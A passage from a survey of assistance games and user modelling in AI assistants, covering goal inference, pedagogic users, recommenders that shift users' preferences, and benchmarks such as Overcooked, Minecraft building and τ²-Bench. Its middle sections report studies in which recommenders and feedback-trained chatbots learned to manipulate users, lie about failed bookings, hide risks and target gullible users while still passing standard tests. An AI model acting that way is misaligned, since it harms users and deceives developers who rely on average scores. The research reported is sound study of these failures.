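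CLIPS assumes that the user makes a plan for both agents, follows their own part and mentions a few important steps of the assistant's part. For each possible goal, it computes such plans and uses a language model to estimate how likely the user's words are under each plan. It then uses Bayes' rule to combine these estimates with the likelihood of the user's actions, which gives a probability for each goal. The assistant chooses the action with the lowest expected cost over the possible goals. It does not treat its own past actions as evidence, because an assistant that had been standing still might otherwise conclude that the user's goal required no help.

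Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared CLIPS with simpler assistants on 30 problems in a grid of doors and keys. The literal assistant in the table took the most efficient action that fitted the literal wording of the instruction. "Correct help chosen" is the share of the available helpful actions that each assistant picked.

| Assistant | Probability given to the true goal | Correct help chosen | Plan length relative to CLIPS |
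|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 97% | 1.00 |
| Words only, with inferred plans | 0.55 | 83% | 1.26 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 40% | 1.68 |
| Literal reading of the words | – | 54% | 1.55 |

A user who has put three plates on the table and asks for forks and knives needs three of each, although the request gives no number. In 25 household problems, plans based on a literal reading of users' requests were 48 per cent longer than those of CLIPS.

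One hundred people each judged half of the grid problems, and their average judgements of how to help correlated at 0.96 with the choices of CLIPS. This is good evidence that people expect listeners to use context, but weaker evidence about how people speak, because the researchers designed the problems and a simulated user carried out the plans. CLIPS also shows that pragmatic interpretation does not always require solving a game. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues fix the user model in advance, which turns the problem into a POMDP, and then apply the QMDP shortcut. As a result, CLIPS never plans to ask which key the user means.

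In *Interactive AI with a Theory of Mind*, Çelikok, Peltola and colleagues (2019) distinguish four kinds of user model: fixed behaviour, a profile learned from data, a user who plans around a system that doesn't change, and a user who plans around a system that adapts. They tested a pragmatic assistant with real users, comparing a version of the second kind of model with a version of the fourth.

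Ten people played a form of Twenty Questions in which the player chose a target word and the system asked whether other words were relevant to it. One version of the system treated every answer as a plain report of relevance. The other modelled the player as anticipating its next question and choosing answers to steer the system. Suppose the target is "violin" and the system asks about "wood". A player who wants to be accurate might say no, while one who expects a yes to lead towards musical instruments might say yes.

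Each participant played both versions with 20 target words. The system that assumed steering found more relevant words, and its lead was statistically significant after 12 questions. *Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners* (2018), a fuller account of the work, explains that the user model treats the player's choice of answers as an MDP. The system then infers what the player wants from the answers. Each side therefore plans as a single agent, but one side's plan includes a model of the other side.

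The study was a small proof of concept with university students and researchers. The experimenters told them to help the system find the word as fast as possible. The study shows that when some people have a reason to teach and can see the system's response to every answer, they teach in a way that a system can use.

### When users do not teach

A pragmatic assistant, which assumes the user is teaching it, can misread a user who is simply doing the task. Milli and Dragan (2019) proved in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* that, in any game with a shared reward, this mistake is at least as bad as interpreting a teacher literally.

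The proof compares four pairs. The literal robot is the best response to a literal user, the pedagogic user does at least as well with that robot as the literal user does, and the pragmatic robot is the best response to the pedagogic user. It follows that:

1. With a pedagogic user, the pragmatic robot does at least as well as the literal one.
2. With a literal robot, the pedagogic user does at least as well as the literal one.
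3. With a literal user, the literal robot does at least as well as the pragmatic one.

Taken together, these rank a literal robot with a pedagogic user above a pragmatic robot with a literal user. The block-building task shows how much can be at stake. If 20 per cent of users want shape A, and the robot knows this, the pair completes the right shape with these frequencies:

| | Literal user | Pedagogic user |
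|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 80% | 80% |
| Pragmatic robot | 60% | 100% |

The literal robot always builds B. The pragmatic robot always builds A for users who want A, but it also builds A for half of the literal users who want B, because they start at the side. The pragmatic robot is the better choice only if more than half of all users teach.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* replies that a pragmatic robot is more responsive to the user, and so gives them more control, even if the robot's user model is wrong. In the example, this is true for anyone who has learned the code, since they can get either shape. But a user who hasn't learned it may get the wrong shape from a robot that is certain it chose correctly.

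Milli and Dragan tested their ranking on data from an earlier experiment by Ho and colleagues, in which 60 people moved through a grid of coloured tiles. Each of three colours was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, so there were eight possible sets of rules. Some participants earned money only for their own moves. Others were told that another person would watch their path and then play a similar game, and that they would also earn that person's points. These teachers tended to visit several safe colours and to walk in loops over them. Milli and Dragan then had literal and pragmatic robots guess the rules from the paths.

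As the proof predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with literal people than the literal robot did with teachers. Even when people were trying to teach, the pragmatic robot was slightly, but not significantly, less accurate than the literal one. It had been more accurate with simulated teachers, so the problem was how real people taught.

One reason is that people teach differently. The pedagogic model described only 70 per cent of the teachers better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated such a mixed group, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But the pragmatic robot was still more accurate than the literal robot in that simulation, so people must also have departed from the model in ways that Milli and Dragan had not identified.

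Giving the robot a more accurate model of behaviour did not help. Milli and Dragan point out that a model can predict actions from goals better but infer goals from actions worse. In their example, two goals sometimes lead to the same ambiguous action. The better predictor gives this action a probability of one third under both goals, so the action is no evidence for either. A second model wrongly gives it two thirds under the second goal. The second goal is twice as common in the data, but both models start with equal probabilities for the two goals. The second model's error happens to offset this, so it infers the goals better. The example depends on the starting probabilities being wrong, but a designer may easily make that mistake.

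Assuming that people were teaching helped in one of the two studies with people but not in the other. Feedback may explain the difference. Çelikok and colleagues' players saw how the system reacted to each answer and could adjust, whereas the people in the grid experiment were teaching another person and got no such feedback. Neither study tested this explanation.

### Teaching by a different code

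Even when a user does teach, the assistant may read the signals the wrong way round. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a user who can press a red or a blue button to ask for a red or a blue object. Matching colours seem natural, but the equations also allow the opposite code, which works just as well if both sides follow it. People often choose the option that stands out in such cases, and *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* does something similar when it starts from how the user would act alone.

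An assistant could also learn the code. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' algorithm for repeated assistance games runs a separate learning process for each user action. In the button example, the assistant would try both objects after blue presses, track the rewards, and do the same for red presses.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that the pair's total loss is at most the loss from imperfect joint planning, plus the loss incurred while the assistant catches up after each change of code, plus a small allowance for chance. They therefore give the user an algorithm that limits the number of code changes to roughly the square root of the number of rounds.

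This method does not require guessing whether or how the user teaches, but the assistant must see the reward after every round. The robot in Chan and colleagues' bandit problem never saw it, and an interface often has only indirect signs of it, such as whether the user closes a suggestion. The user may also want something different in every round, but the guarantee holds only if those wants do not depend on what happened in earlier rounds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove fundamental limits on learning to assist when the user's wants do depend on earlier rounds.

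## Assistants that change what users want

What a user wants may depend on what the assistant did earlier. Hidden-goal models exclude this by assuming that the assistant cannot change the goal. The users who gained skill or lost trust changed how they pursued their goals, but kept the goals themselves. An assistant that can alter what people want may earn more reward that way than by helping them. The argument has three premises:

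1. The assistant maximises a reward that it reads from the user's behaviour, such as clicks or ratings.
2. This behaviour depends on the user's tastes, beliefs and habits, and the assistant's actions can alter these.
3. Some of the alternatives within the assistant's reach produce more of the rewarded behaviour than the user's present tastes, beliefs and habits do, and the gain is larger than the cost of the change.

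If all three premises hold, the policy with the highest expected reward changes the user. A good enough training method can find that policy even if the assistant has no intention to manipulate. The first two premises are hard to deny for a system that learns from clicks, so most of the doubt concerns the third premise and whether real training methods can find such a policy.

### A news app with two kinds of story

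Suppose a news app shows one story a day and earns a reward of 1 for each click. (All the numbers are invented.) At first, the user clicks on in-depth reports with probability 0.6 and on outrage pieces with probability 0.3. After five days of outrage pieces, the user's taste changes permanently, and the probabilities become 0.2 for in-depth reports and 0.9 for outrage pieces.

Showing reports for 30 days earns 30 × 0.6 = 18 clicks on average. Showing outrage pieces earns

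5 × 0.3 + 25 × 0.9 = 24 clicks

so the app does better by changing the user's taste. Over N days the totals are 0.6N and 0.9N − 3, which means that the change pays only if the app plans more than ten days ahead. A myopic app would show reports.

State augmentation fixed the model of trust, but it doesn't help here, because value iteration will find the outrage plan when the state includes the user's taste.

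### Harmless learning, welcome influence and unwelcome influence

The same numbers can describe very different situations. In a music app, the new item could be jazz. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) points out that people may not know how much they enjoy a genre until they try it. A user who discovers jazz this way has learned something about themselves, and few people would object.

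A user might also ask the app to get them into the habit of reading foreign news. The first five days are dull, but the user endorsed the change in advance. The outrage pieces are different because a user who knew their effect would have refused them.

In all three cases, the click probability for the new item rises from 0.3 to 0.9. The MDP is the same, so its optimal policy is the same. The cases differ in how the user judges the change, and clicks do not record that judgment.

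Asking the user would help only if someone decided when to ask. The table shows the value of each 30-day plan under three different tastes, with a story's click probability taken as its value to the user.

| Taste used to judge every story | Reports | Outrage pieces |
|---|---|---|
| The user's original taste | 18 | 9 |
| The user's taste on the day | 18 | 24 |
| The user's taste at the end | 18 | 27 |

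The original taste favours reports, and the other two standards favour outrage pieces. The probabilities do not determine which standard is right.

### Rewards that change with the user

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this as a dynamic reward MDP. The model adds a set Θ of cognitive states, which cover anything that affects how the user evaluates an outcome. Each state θ has its own reward function R_θ, and the transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) describes how both the world and the user change. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best according to R_θ for every θ the user could reach.

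In an ambiguous problem, the designer has to choose whose evaluation counts at each step. After that choice, the problem reduces to an ordinary MDP, though the state may need to include the whole history. A single-agent model can therefore represent any of these choices, but the designer still has to make one, even with a richer state or a better solver.

Their main example is a system that can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. In his natural state, Bob values exposure at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once influenced, he values exposure at 100 and being left alone at −100. Over three steps, scored by the values Bob holds at each step, exposure earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and leaving him alone earns 30.

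Another example has the same numbers. Diana is tired and doesn't want her digital trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once she is exercising she is glad of the nudges. Many people would forbid the influence on Bob but allow the influence on Diana. If they are right, no rule that uses only the numbers can be right in both cases. A fuller description might distinguish the two cases, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that designers could get all the relevant information from users.

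They also consider problems with two reward functions and a change that cannot be undone. They prove that influencing the user is optimal over a long enough horizon if each moment is scored by the reward function the user has at that moment, and the user's long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best available without it. In the news app, these averages are 0.9 after the change and 0.6 without it.

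### Simulated users of a recommender

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) had earlier tested whether a recommender would learn to exploit such an incentive. Each simulated user's preference was a direction on a circle. Users started near 130 degrees, but made more predictable choices near 80 and 270 degrees, where a recommender could earn more engagement. Over time, users moved towards preferences that they expected the recommender to satisfy.

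The researchers trained one recommender for immediate engagement and another, by reinforcement learning, for engagement over the whole interaction. A penalised version of the second also had to choose items that users would have valued both under their initial preferences and under the preferences they would have developed if items had been recommended at random. The researchers call the changes in preferences under random recommendation "natural preference shifts".

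| Preferences used to judge the chosen items | Myopic | Long-horizon | Long-horizon, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those the user had at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender drove users into one region of the circle. It earned the most engagement when measured by users' preferences at the time, but scored slightly below zero by the other two standards. The myopic recommender pushed users the same way, though less strongly. The penalty reversed this pattern but reduced engagement by about 30 per cent. The penalised recommender was trained to maximise the sum, so its high sum is unsurprising.

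In a more useful test, the researchers tried the method without direct knowledge of people's preferences. They trained a neural network on records of what users had seen and chosen, then trained new recommenders on this learned user model. The penalised recommender still reached a true sum of 15.52, compared with 3.36 for the unpenalised one. But the learned model's estimate for the unpenalised recommender was 7.17, more than twice the true value. A company relying on the learned model would have ranked the two recommenders correctly but underestimated how bad the unpenalised one was.

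Carroll and colleagues designed their environment so that manipulation would earn a higher reward. Their experiment shows that ordinary training can produce a manipulative policy, but it does not measure how often real recommenders have such an incentive.

### Chatbots trained on user feedback

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, looked for the same incentive in language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that already had safety training. In each round it talked to users played by other language models, who gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers retrained it on that feedback. There were four settings:

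- In therapy conversations, users wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and liked replies that supported this. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
- In booking conversations, the booking tool failed, but users couldn't see the error. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip.
- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful. Those who did had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and more users went ahead.
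- In political conversations, the chatbot learned to agree strongly with the user's views, however extreme.

The booking and advice settings fit the argument best because the chatbot changed what users believed or decided. In the other two settings, it exploited wishes users already had.

In another experiment, only some therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement, and their descriptions hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users made up 2 per cent of the total, the chatbot learned to give them harmful encouragement and behaved properly with everyone else. Its scores on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy) were no worse than before training. A developer who looked only at average behaviour could easily miss the problem.

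Williams and colleagues found the same kind of harm in the Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. But they didn't test real users, and they describe the feedback in the advice setting as unrealistic. Conversations lasted only one or two rounds because training on longer ones was unstable. The study is good evidence that flawed feedback can produce targeted manipulation, but it doesn't test whether a chatbot would slowly reshape someone's tastes, as the news app does.

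*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) examines reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the common practice of training chatbots on people's judgements of their replies. The paper proves that sycophancy increases when sycophantic replies are overrepresented among the chatbot's high-reward replies, so the effect depends on errors in the feedback and is not inevitable.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies preference models, which stand in for human raters during training. The researchers had a preference model pick the best of several candidate replies, and increased the number of candidates to test the effect of stronger optimisation. The model sometimes picked replies that could disempower the user, even when better ones were available, but it did not strongly prefer them. Raw user feedback had suggested a stronger preference for such replies. The researchers warn that training with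 preference models may still miss long-term harm if ratings mainly capture momentary satisfaction.

### Whether a second decision-maker helps

An assistance game seems to remove the incentive to change what the user wants, because both agents' reward depends on θ, what the user really wants, instead of on clicks. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) explains that manipulating the user would only make a source of information less reliable and would not change the reward function. Laidlaw and colleagues also state that assistance games remove incentives for deception. If θ is the news reader's original taste, outrage pieces score 9 and reports 18, so the app has no incentive to change the reader.

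The protection comes from the assumption that θ is fixed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define θ as a set of "static reward parameters". A single-agent model with the same fixed θ would also give scores of 9 and 18. If θ can change and both agents receive the reward for its current value, the scores are 24 and 18 again. A user who maximised this shared reward would even help the app change their taste.

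The assumption can also mislead an assistant whose user does change. Suppose the app assigns probability 0.95 to the original taste and 0.05 to the taste for outrage, and assumes that the user's taste is permanent. An accidental run of outrage pieces then changes the user, who clicks on four out of four. Each click is three times as likely under the taste for outrage as under the original taste, so the app's probability for the taste for outrage rises from 0.05 to 0.81. The app treats the clicks as evidence of what the user always wanted, because its model cannot represent a change that the app caused.

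Manipulation can be optimal in an assistance game even when θ is fixed. *Human Control* (2023) gives an example in which the user prefers one of three options. When manipulated, one kind of user requests the next option along, while another kind still requests the preferred option. An assistant that considers the first kind more likely will manipulate the user and then correct for the shift to infer the true preference. If the user is of the second kind, this correction always leads to the wrong option.

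Giving the user and the assistant separate rewards at least makes the conflict visible. If the app's reward is clicks and the user's reward follows their original taste, the outrage plan gives the app 24 and the user 9, while reports give each 18. The model can then predict how users might defend themselves. In *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), a user can click less to stop recommendations from shifting their opinion. A user who gradually withdraws returns to their innate opinion. One who adjusts their clicking to the amount of drift can keep the drift within a chosen limit and still click at a moderate rate.

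*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) finds that such an adaptive policy also limits drift better than a fixed one in a social network where everyone else is passive, though the user consumes less content as a result. Unlike a single-agent model, these models include a user who foresees the influence and resists it. However, both measure drift from an innate opinion, so they assume that the user's innate preferences are the ones that count.

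A modeller could avoid that answer by treating the earlier and later selves as separate people whom the assistant serves, but would then have to combine their interests. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) note in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* that impossibility theorems from voting theory apply when one assistant serves several people with different payoffs. Serving one changing person is harder still, because the assistant's actions help determine which later self will exist.

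### Remedies and their objections

Shortening the planning horizon removes some incentives to change what users want. A news app that plans ten days ahead or less gains nothing from outrage. But short horizons create other incentives. Carroll and colleagues show this with clickbait, which earns a click now but loses the user's trust later. A system that looks one step ahead always chooses clickbait, while one that plans further ahead avoids it. They find no horizon that is safe in general.

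Judging everything by the user's initial preferences would protect the news reader, but it can also prevent people from changing. If Bob already believed in conspiracy theories when the designer measured his preferences, the assistant would keep him that way, and draw him back if he changed his mind. Measuring again may not help, because Bob, once influenced, would ask to stay as he is. Initial preferences can even favour a change that the user will regret. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to become a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that serves this ambition will push him to become a poet and keep him from quitting.

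The natural preferences of the 2022 study allow for people changing on their own, but they require a baseline for how the user would have developed without the assistant. A random recommender only approximates this baseline, since it also influences what people see. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue more generally that no system that structures interaction is neutral, and that even asking people what they prefer can shape the answer. For instance, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. Under a natural baseline, an assistant also gets no credit for improving on how a person would have developed alone, which is the purpose of a tutor or a therapy chatbot.

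A stricter remedy forbids any influence on preferences, but in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the assistant could then only do nothing. They propose instead to accept a policy only if every self the user could become would judge it at least as good as doing nothing, and to choose among such policies one that no other policy improves on for every self. This permits influence that all the selves welcome. It forbids exposing Bob, but it also forbids nudging Diana, because the tired Diana objects.

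Designers can also try to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. Williams and colleagues had another language model do this before each round of training. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking setting the chatbot switched from lying about bookings to discouraging users from making them, which was harder to detect. Adding ordinary safety data did little in the therapy setting, even at 75 per cent of the training data. It did improve the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, which could give a developer false confidence.

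The remaining proposals try to identify which changes are legitimate. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) studies people whose moral judgements shift over time, and argues that an assistant should follow a change that comes from careful thought, but might ignore one that occurs because the person stopped considering all the information. Kanwal and Tran want designers to govern how preferences develop, so that changes are coherent, well informed, free of manipulation and endorsed on reflection.

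These criteria fit the three versions of the news app better than click counts do, but they require evidence about why a person changed, which clicks alone do not provide. Endorsement also depends on when the person judges the change. Bob endorses his conversion after he has been influenced, and Diana, when tired, rejects a nudge that she will later be glad of. A user could settle some cases beforehand by telling the assistant which changes to encourage, as the reader who wanted to follow foreign news did. That gives the earlier self authority over the later one, and the assistant still needs a rule for when the reader asks it to stop.

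## Experiments that compare the two approaches

One assistant may outperform another in an experiment because it was trained with a user who made their own decisions, because its user model was more accurate, or because its solver was better. Most comparisons change several of these factors at once. A study of a cooking game comes closest to separating them, and it found that the single-agent approach performed better.

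### Self-play in a shared kitchen

Self-play trains an agent by having it play with copies of itself, and has produced programs that beat experts at Go and StarCraft. In a cooperative game, it searches for two policies that work well together, so it is an approximate way to find the joint optimum. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, tested what happens when a person replaces one of the two agents.

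The researchers expected that assuming perfect play from the other player would hurt a program's score in cooperative games but not in competitive ones. In their small competitive game, the program assumes that its opponent will play perfectly and expects 3 points. If the opponent makes a mistake, the program gets 7. In the cooperative version, the program picks the branch where a perfect partner would earn them both 8 points, but they get 1 if the partner makes a mistake.

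The main experiment used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, and carry the soup to a counter for 20 points. The cooks can get in each other's way, and in one of the five kitchens neither can serve a soup alone.

In each kitchen, Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games played by pairs of people. They divided the recordings in two and trained an imitation model on each half. The first model served as a training partner, and the second stood in for a person in simulated tests. They then compared three agents: one trained by self-play, one trained with a changing population of other agents, and one trained with the first imitation model. All three used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. For the third agent, they treated the imitation model's choices as part of the environment,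 which is the single-agent construction.

In simulation, the first two agents scored very well with partners like themselves and far worse with the stand-in person. The third agent, trained with the imitation model, did much better with that person. Sixty people then each played all five kitchens with one of the three agents. The third agent scored higher than the other two in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the remaining two. Its overall lead over each of the others was statistically significant.

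The self-play agents had learned habits that people did not share. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they moved as if everyone would walk in one direction, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. In another kitchen, they used only the top pot, and stood waiting for the person to deliver soup from it while the person was filling the bottom one.

The gain here came from a better user model. The learning algorithm was the same for all three agents, and the most successful one had a partner that made no decisions of its own. (It began training in self-play and moved gradually to the imitation model, so its training was not purely single-agent.)

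A test in two kitchens shows that a planner's performance depends heavily on how accurately it models its partner. One planner computed the best joint plan for both cooks and revised it after every move. It did badly with the stand-in person, largely because the stand-in moved more slowly than the plan assumed. A planner that knew the stand-in's exact policy did better, but one that used the other imitation model got stuck in loops, even though that model and the stand-in both came from recordings of the same kind of game.

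The agent trained with the imitation model had a smaller advantage over the self-play agents with real people than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people adapted to the self-play agents. In the smallest kitchen, for example, those agents kept taking one route to the serving counter even when someone was blocking it, and people could learn to stay out of the way. The agent trained with the imitation model could not learn to exploit such adjustments, because its simulated partner never made any.

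### Partners made without human data

Imitation models behave more randomly than self-play agents, so training with one exposes an agent to more varied situations. Carroll and colleagues considered whether this variety, more than the models' resemblance to people, explained their result. They thought this unlikely, but later work has shown that variety in training can help a lot.

One popular method, fictitious co-play, trains several self-play agents separately and saves copies of each at early, middle and late stages of training. These copies differ in habits and skill. The final agent then trains with all the copies, which no longer learn.

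The collection of training partners can still leave out ways that people behave. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where tomato soup takes many more moves than onion soup, so partners trained only to score points all cook onions. A person who dislikes onions may collect only tomatoes, and an agent that has never trained with such a partner ruins the soup. The paper therefore recommends including partners whose preferences lower the score.

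*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained agents on deliberately different conventions and tested them with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen. People scored an average of 3.25 with an expert human partner. Only the best of the four agents exceeded that score, and the difference was statistically significant.

Carroll and colleagues also suggested that self-play might work better if a single agent had to handle many kitchens. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, report that Jha and colleagues later found that it did. However, self-play across many environments does not remove private conventions. Zhang and colleagues tested agents trained this way on a task in which two agents had to meet at one of two goals. The agents coped with new goal positions but did worse with unfamiliar partners.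 When both the positions and the partner were new, they scored about half as much as agents trained with many partners as well as many environments.

Zhang and colleagues' method first trains a collection of self-play agents across many generated kitchens, then trains the final agent with them. The final agent also learns to predict the next state of the game, which requires it to anticipate its partner. Seventy-three people played two kitchens with this agent and five others, in random order. They scored significantly more points with the new agent than with any of the others, and rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating. The new agent had never trained in those two kitchens, although four of the other five had.

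The final stage of this training is a single-agent problem, because the partners follow fixed policies and the hidden variable is which partner the agent has met. Self-play between two learning agents only supplies the user models. None of the six agents learned from recordings of people, so the study does not test whether recordings would still improve an agent trained with many partners.

### An interface that trains with a simulated user

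Designers of a new interface usually have no recordings of people using it. Recordings of an older interface may be a poor substitute, because people behave differently once an interface starts to adapt. *MARLUI* (Langerak, Christen and colleagues, 2022) addresses both problems by training a simulated user and an adaptive interface together, whereas the menu planner of Todi and colleagues relied on fixed models of how people search a menu.

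Their main task takes place in virtual reality. The user has to change a game character to match a target. The character has five attributes, such as shoes and shirt, with three options each, which makes 3⁵ = 243 possible characters. A toolbar shows three options at a time, and a "Next" button brings up others. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The interface agent chooses the three options to show. It can see the character and the user's recent selections, but not the target.
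2. The simulated user, which knows the target, chooses a button.
3. A fixed model of human movement calculates how long the hand takes to get there and where it lands. It hits the intended button about 96 per cent of the time.
4. Both agents receive the same reward and adjust their policies.

The reward is

−α × (share of attributes still wrong) − (1 − α) × (decision time + movement time)

plus 1 when the character matches the target. The weight α sets the balance between accuracy and speed. Because the reward is shared, this is a Dec-POMDP, and both policies change during training.

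Langerak and colleagues compared the resulting toolbar with three others. One was static and showed the options for one attribute per page. The other two used standard classifiers, a support vector machine and a Bayes classifier, to predict the user's next selection. Six people had supplied more than 3,000 interactions with the static toolbar to train these classifiers. Twelve other people then tried all four toolbars.

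| Toolbar | Clicks per task | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|
| MARLUI | 4.23 | 12.76 |
| Bayes classifier | 4.12 | 11.80 |
| Support vector machine | 4.40 | 12.80 |
| Static | 6.19 | 12.60 |

Participants needed about a third fewer clicks with MARLUI than with the static toolbar, a significant difference. MARLUI did not differ significantly from the two classifiers, but a study with 12 participants could easily have missed a modest difference. The simulated user therefore seems to have been a workable replacement for a small set of recordings.

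MARLUI reduced the number of clicks but did not save time, because each click took about 3 seconds on average, compared with 2 seconds for the static toolbar. Langerak and colleagues suggest that people became familiar with the static toolbar's fixed order, an effect missing from their simulated user. Todi and colleagues had included this effect through their surprise penalty, so the problem lies in the user model, and adding a second decision-maker does not fix it.

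Training two agents together did not lead to the failures seen in Overcooked, perhaps because the task gave them little opportunity to develop private conventions. A person who clicks the options they need will make progress whatever the interface agent expects. But the study did not include an interface agent trained with a simulated user that had finished learning, so it cannot show whether letting the simulated user adapt helped.

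### A building assistant in Minecraft

Laidlaw and colleagues ran the largest test of an assistance game so far, in which an assistant helps a user build a house. Only the user sees the blueprint. Both can move around a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions and place or break blocks, which gives the assistant more than 20,000 possible actions. Each correct change to a block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1.

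Laidlaw and colleagues first trained an assistant with PPO, the same method that had worked in Overcooked. It easily learned to build a house that it could see, but gave almost no help when the house was unknown. The scoring rule explains part of the difficulty. A change that is correct with probability p earns on average

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

so it loses points unless p is more than one half. An untrained assistant that is right one time in ten would lose 0.8 points per change, while doing nothing costs nothing. The clearest lesson from early experience is therefore to stop building. The user's actions also affect the shared reward, which makes it harder for the assistant to tell what its own actions contributed.

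To reduce this noise, Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks and added a training signal that encouraged correct placement. The assistant built a little more, but they warn that training with such a reward no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by keeping the user from working.

The AssistanceZero algorithm separates prediction from action. A neural network with memory takes the game's history as input and produces four outputs: a policy, an estimate of future reward, a prediction of the block at every position in the finished house, and a prediction of the user's next action. The program chooses actions with Monte Carlo tree search, as Todi and colleagues did for menus, but without access to the blueprint. At each simulated step, it therefore draws a user action from the network's prediction and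 scores the user's and the assistant's actions by averaging over the finished houses that the network predicts are possible. When the search reaches a new situation, it uses the network's estimate of future reward instead of simulating further.

The network then learns from what happened and from the true blueprint, which is available during training. The table shows results for houses that did not appear in training, with the same imitation model acting as the user each time.

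| Assistant | Share of house built by assistant | User's block actions | Share of house completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 200 | 70.8% |
| PPO, first version | 0.0% | 203 | 71.6% |
| PPO, best version | 7.2% | 191 | 74.1% |
| AssistanceZero | 27.0% | 158 | 79.8% |

This gain came from the solver, since the game and the user model were the same. The assistant did just as well when the researchers switched off the search after training, so faster hardware or longer computation during use does not explain the gain. The assistant did need memory, however, and contributed nothing in a separate test without it.

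Laidlaw and colleagues also compared eight user models. Two of them learned to build houses purely by maximising reward. They predicted real people's actions badly and finished nearly every house within ten minutes, while people had completed 80 per cent on average. Models trained only to imitate people predicted individual actions well, but their small errors accumulated, and the best predictor among them had completed only 41 per cent by then. A combination of imitation and tree search predicted almost as well and completed 75 per cent. Assistants trained with such combined models did best overall when paired with all eight user models. Those trained with the reward-maximising models did worst, so it was a mistake to assume that people play optimally, as it had been in Overcooked.

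The final assistant, AssistanceZero, trained with the combined model and was then compared with two assistants based on imitation. The first learned to predict what users do and acted when it was confident. The second was also trained on recordings of a skilled person helping others. These two built 2.3 and 2.9 per cent of the house, while AssistanceZero built 26.0 per cent. The comparison changes the objective, the training data and the solver at once. The recordings of skilled help came from only nine sessions, so the result is weak evidence of how far imitation could go with more data.

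In the study with real users, sixteen people did a practice round and then each built the same house alone, with the better-trained imitation assistant, with AssistanceZero, and with an expert human helper, in varying order. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they rated the imitation assistant 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human 4.0. They needed significantly fewer block actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. After a person broke one or two wrong blocks, it removed others like them.

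The assistant is a best response to a fixed model of people, although Laidlaw and colleagues present this as a success for assistance games. Even when correcting the assistant, the user need not be trying to teach it, because breaking a wrong block earns a point anyway. The study shows that a very large single-agent problem with a hidden goal can be solved in practice, and that this can help real people. It does not test whether training with a user who adapted would have produced a better assistant.

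### Language models and users who act

Customer service software often has to guide a person through steps that it cannot carry out itself. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests how well assistants based on language models do this. In its telecom tasks, a customer, played by another language model, reports a fault such as missing mobile data. The assistant can look up accounts and switch on roaming, and the customer can check the phone and turn off airplane mode. A program then checks whether the phone works, so the score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the conversation.

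Barres and colleagues describe the test as a Dec-POMDP and ran it in three modes:

- In the normal mode, the assistant and the customer each control their own tools.
- In the no-user mode, the assistant controls all the tools and receives a written summary of the problem.
- In the third mode, the assistant receives the full list of correct steps but has to get the customer to carry out their part.

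Moving from the no-user mode to the normal one cut the success rate by 18 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and by 25 for its o4-mini. Scores were higher than in the normal mode when the models were given the list of steps, so they had trouble with both reasoning and guiding the customer.

Not all of the drop is the price of a second decision-maker. The summary in the no-user mode also states what counts as success, information that the assistant must otherwise obtain through conversation. And the simulated customer makes mistakes. When annotators checked 50 telecom conversations, they found customer errors in 16 per cent, including 6 per cent with an error that made the task impossible. (In the older retail and airline tasks, where the customer can only talk, 40 and 47 per cent of conversations contained errors.)

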